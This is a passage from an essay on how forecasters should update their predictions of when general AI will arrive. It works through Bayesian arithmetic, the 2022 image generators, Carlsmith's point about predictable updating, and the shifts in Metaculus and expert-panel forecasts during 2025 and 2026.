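Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster gives 30% to general AI arriving early, which for her means before 2040. She thinks about whether image models will be good enough for professional artwork by 2022. If general AI is coming early, she gives this a probability of 0.6, and if it is not, 0.3. There are two ways in which she could end up seeing such models:

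- General AI is coming early and the models appear: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.
- General AI is not coming early and the models appear anyway: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The total chance of seeing them is 0.39. If she sees them, her probability of early general AI should be 0.18/0.39, or 46%. The chance that 2022 ends without them is 0.61, which is the sum of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for the case where general AI comes early and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for the case where it doesn't. Her probability should then fall to 0.12/0.61, or 20%.

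In 2020 she doesn't know which of these will happen. Weighting each result by its chance gives 0.39 × 46% + 0.61 × 20%, or about 30%, which is her starting estimate. This is true whatever numbers she chooses. If she expected her future estimate to average 40%, she would already have reason to believe 40%.

The rule applies to the average change. She has a 61% chance of moving down by 10 points and a 39% chance of moving up by 16. A person can know that their opinion will probably fall without making a mistake, as long as the less likely rise would be larger.

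Now suppose she had thought good image models were almost inevitable, with a probability of 0.97 if general AI is coming early and 0.93 if it is not.

| Probability of good image models if general AI is early / not early | Likelihood ratio | Chance of seeing them | Her forecast if she sees them | Her forecast if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.3 | 2 | 39% | 46% | 20% |
| 0.97 / 0.93 | 1.04 | 94% | 31% | 16% |

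The pictures are the same in both rows and just as impressive, but in the second row they change her forecast by only one point because she expected them whether or not general AI was coming early. Their absence would have changed it a lot, because it would have surprised her in either case, and more so if general AI was coming early.

PaLM's results belonged in the second row for TemetNosce, who had expected models to keep improving as they grew. A forecaster who had seriously doubted that scaling would continue had good reason to change their date. It is harder to believe that enough forecasters had such doubts in March 2022 to justify a ten-year change, especially since they had already learned something similar from GPT-3.

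Repeated swings in a forecast can also be a sign that the forecaster is reacting to noise. If a good Bayesian starts at probability p, the squares of all her later changes add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time she learns the truth. Starting from 30%, that is 0.21. A move of 16 points adds about 0.026 to the sum, so after eight such moves up and down she should suspect that she has been reacting to noise. Metaculus's date for general AI, on the harder question, was 2036 at one point in July 2022 and 2043 in September. The formula doesn't apply to dates, but it's hard to think of anything that happened in those two months that justified a seven-year change.

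### What skill at pictures says about general ability

Applying the calculation to creative AI requires an estimate of how likely good machine-made pictures were if general AI was still far away. People who thought art needed a whole mind would have said very unlikely. On Hofstadter's 1979 view of music, machine-made art that moved people would have been strong evidence that general intelligence was close. But EMI later produced music that moved him, and no general intelligence followed. Anyone who remembered that had reason to treat DALL-E 2 as weaker evidence that general AI was near.

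The best reason for a large change in forecasts is that developers built image generators in much the same way as their other successful systems. Cope spent years writing rules for music that were of no use for chess. OpenAI built DALL-E 2 by training large neural networks on a great many examples, as developers had already done for text, speech and games. Google also improved Imagen's pictures by giving it a larger language model. A method that has worked in several fields with little in common is more likely to work in the next one.

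Gwern, who later judged the five-prompt bet, reasoned this way in his 2022 essay *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He argued that AI had progressed almost entirely through better hardware and better use of it, and that elaborate specialised systems kept losing to larger versions of ordinary networks. He expected AI to generate video next and music at some point, and both happened. He also noted that, for most people, image generation had suddenly gone from producing funny blobs to being able to replace a hired illustrator, and he thought programs that operate a computer might improve as abruptly.

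Gwern's successful predictions support the idea of a general method more than the pictures alone do, because he made them in advance. But his record was mixed. He expected the large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and the release of ChatGPT soon proved him wrong. He also hoped for a larger Gato that would chat, write programs, make images and control robots. He later wrote that Google dropped the project to build a rival to ChatGPT, so Gato, which had impressed forecasters in May 2022, never had the test that would have shown how general it was.

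This account also makes the method seem more uniform than it was. Diffusion models work differently from large language models, and Gwern himself wrote that nobody had expected them to take over image generation. The success of image generators therefore showed that researchers could find some design that learns from huge collections of examples, but not that the design behind PaLM could do everything.

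The case for a small update begins with the advantages that pictures had. Captioned images were plentiful, viewers overlooked small errors, and users could quickly discard bad results. These advantages would have made good pictures likely in any world with enough computing power, whether or not general AI was near, which puts the forecaster in the second row of the table. Most office work has fewer of these advantages. An accountant choosing among twenty sets of accounts, for example, still has to know which one is right.

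This argument is persuasive now, but few people made it before 2021, when forecasters usually predicted that artists would be among the last to lose work. A forecaster who decides afterwards that the pictures were always 93% likely avoids an update by rewriting her old opinion. To update honestly, she has to use the probabilities she actually held, and she also has to accept that her sense of what is hard for machines is unreliable. That should make her less certain in both directions, since folding laundry may turn out to be much harder than it looks and proving theorems much easier.

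Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. DALL-E 2, Imagen, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all appeared within five months. If the forecaster doubled her odds for each of them, her probability would rise from 30% to 87%. But once one team had succeeded, others using similar methods and data were very likely to succeed too, whether or not general AI was near, so the last three systems should have changed her estimate little.

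A modest change in forecasts seems about right for the pictures of 2022, because the programs that made them could do nothing else, and even the weaker Metaculus question requires one system with several unrelated abilities. GPT-4o's success with the five prompts is better evidence because it is a single model for text and images. Metaculus users also seem to treat artistic success and general ability as separate. In a June 2026 copy of the site's list, 34 people gave a 62% chance that a song created by AI would enter the Billboard Hot 100 before 2027 (Metaculus), while the forecast date for weakly general AI was still two years away.

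### Accepting an argument and feeling it

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote about people who change their minds each time a better model appears. The essay is about the risk of catastrophe, not art, but the pattern is the same. Someone tries GPT-4, is impressed, and becomes much more worried. This makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to get that good so soon, but otherwise they should have been just as worried the day before. Carlsmith argued that people can already predict that AI will improve a great deal, and should be as worried now as they expect to be, on average, when they see it happen.

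He included himself. He had written a long report on the risk and accepted its arguments, but part of him still treated the subject as unreal. New models made it feel real, though he learned little from them that he hadn't already believed. He recommended imagining the future evidence in detail, asking how one would react to it, and correcting one's opinion in advance.

Hofstadter had the same experience with EMI, whose music shook him in a way that no description of the program would have. A description can convey nearly the same facts as a performance but have a very different effect.

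Arithmetic helps to check whether such a feeling is reasonable. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that good evidence will ever raise their estimate to 50%, because 10% of 50% is already 5%. If they read about the models likely to come out next year and think, "I'd probably be at 50% if I saw that," then either 5% is too low or they expect to overreact.

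People often expect to overreact, which limits Carlsmith's advice. Someone who knows they will panic for a week after each new release has no reason to panic now. The advice also applies only to beliefs, so feeling worse about an unchanged probability is not a Bayesian mistake, just as it is not irrational for a patient to be more frightened on the day of an operation. However, people cannot always tell whether their belief or their mood has changed.

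Seeing a system can also supply information that no description contains. A person who correctly predicted "good pictures by 2022" still had to learn that the generators would produce convincing light and give people six fingers. Kokotajlo's point also applies here, since someone who hasn't thought a subject through may know that they will change their mind when they do, but can't yet know in which direction.

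### Later dates while the models improved

From 2025 to the summer of 2026, forecasters moved their date for weakly general AI later, even though AI systems kept improving. On 31 August 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. The table also includes forecasts for the harder question where they are available.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
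|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | – | July 2031 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The question's page does little to explain why forecasters changed their dates. Users can vote on the factors they consider important. In the copy from October 2025, the two leading factors were a war over Taiwan and a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna (Anthony (2020)).

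Rob Wiblin, who presents the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a fuller account in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). He begins with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models caused great excitement in late 2024 and early 2025. Developers trained them on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and many people hoped that the skill would spread to messier work. By the end of 2025 it had become clear that a model could get much better at mathematics and still be unable to book a flight reliably.

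Wiblin adds that more than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving the models longer to think. Increasing thinking time from nothing to a minute is feasible, but increasing it from one minute to a hundred for every request would take more chips than exist. He also mentions that AI systems do not learn on the job as a new employee does. He is not sure his explanation is right, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had always found something else to increase.

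Two forecasters drew opposite conclusions from the same year of AI development. The newsletter Future Perfect reported that the researcher François Chollet now expected general AI sooner, because models had become better at recalling and applying what they had learned, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected it later, because models still could not learn continuously.

Forecasters can reasonably push their dates back during fast progress if they had thought even faster progress possible. Ryan Greenblatt did this in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had seen fairly good arguments that by then AI might complete, half the time, programming tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not that fast, so he concluded that AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely than he had thought.

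These arguments explain the second half of 2025 better than 2026. In February 2026, an update to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reported that experts were moving their dates earlier again after a series of strong programming models. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared well-known forecasters who had published more than one date. Almost all who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. On Metaculus, the date for general AI also moved slightly earlier between January and June, but the date for weakly general AI moved later.

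Much of that difference could be due to the passage of time. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Interpolating between those dates gives a chance of about 34% that it would arrive before 20 June 2026. It had not arrived by then, so anyone who held this view had to rule out the earlier dates and scale up the remaining 66% to 100%. The new 50% date is therefore where the old forecast reached 67% (34% plus half of 66%), which is around the first half of 2029.

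In June 2026, forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by June 2028. They had moved this date later by less than the passage of time alone required, which suggests that the new models made them more optimistic. A 50% date can move later for years without any bad news about AI, and then suddenly be settled when the event happens.

Somebody also has to show that one system passes all four tests, a practical obstacle that TemetNosce had foreseen. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which an opponent tries to make the system fail. The Loebner competition has closed, and companies have little commercial reason to recreate it or to have their best models explore an Atari game from 1984. As a result, an AI might be able to pass all four tests long before anyone demonstrates it.

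By late October 2026, forecasters had moved their date for weakly general AI earlier, to September 2027, and their date for general AI to November 2030 (Metaculus). A quarter of the probability for weakly general AI was on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of those forecasters may have believed that an existing system qualified and was only waiting for a ruling, and others may not have reviewed their answers for some time.

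80,000 Hours thinks that opinion swings more than the technology changes, and that both the calm of October 2025 and the renewed urgency of February 2026 probably went too far. It also suggests that models had crossed a threshold of usefulness, much as image generators had in 2022.

### Whether the experts expected too little

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

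The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question was about the longest software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, a measure from the research organisation METR that defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3.

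On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by about 84% of the increase that experts had expected by December. One more doubling by the end of the year would bring it to over six hours. Progress was evidently faster than the experts had expected, although this was one benchmark, and a single model can be unusually good at it.

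Panel members' broader opinions changed much less. In 2025 and 2026 they rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The same panel put AGI much later than Metaculus did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming they would, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that most of the panel would not agree before 2100, so the experts' overall 50% year is later. An expert who held all the median views would reach an overall 50% chance when her conditional chance was 62.5%. Interpolating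 between her conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 puts that year at about 2057.

Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The institute's AGI has to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. Metaculus's weakly general AI has to pass a school mathematics test. Someone could consistently expect the weakly general AI in 2027 and the institute's AGI in 2050, though they would have to expect rather slow progress in between.

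Accurate short-term forecasts also don't show which of the distant dates for general AI is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents who expected general AI soon and those who expected it late did about equally well, so the year's results gave little reason to prefer one group's date to the other's. 80,000 Hours adds that the respondents were roughly right on average about benchmarks but far too low on revenue. They expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached about $30 billion.

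In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed AGI forecasts for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They found that over five years, expert surveys (including AI Impacts'), forecasting sites and models based on computing power all moved towards earlier dates. They think this consistency across independent methods strengthens the signal, but warn that nobody's calibration can be measured because no AGI forecasts have been settled yet.

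The forecasting methods are less independent than they look. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, the best known of those based on computing power, estimated that someone could afford to train an AI with as much computing power as a human brain by 2052. Two years later she changed her own median estimate to 2040. Alexander, who had hoped that an explicit model would be protected from the mood of the moment, counted four reasons for the change. About one and a half of them were that GPT models were more impressive than she had expected. The same models had led forecasters on Metaculus to change their dates.
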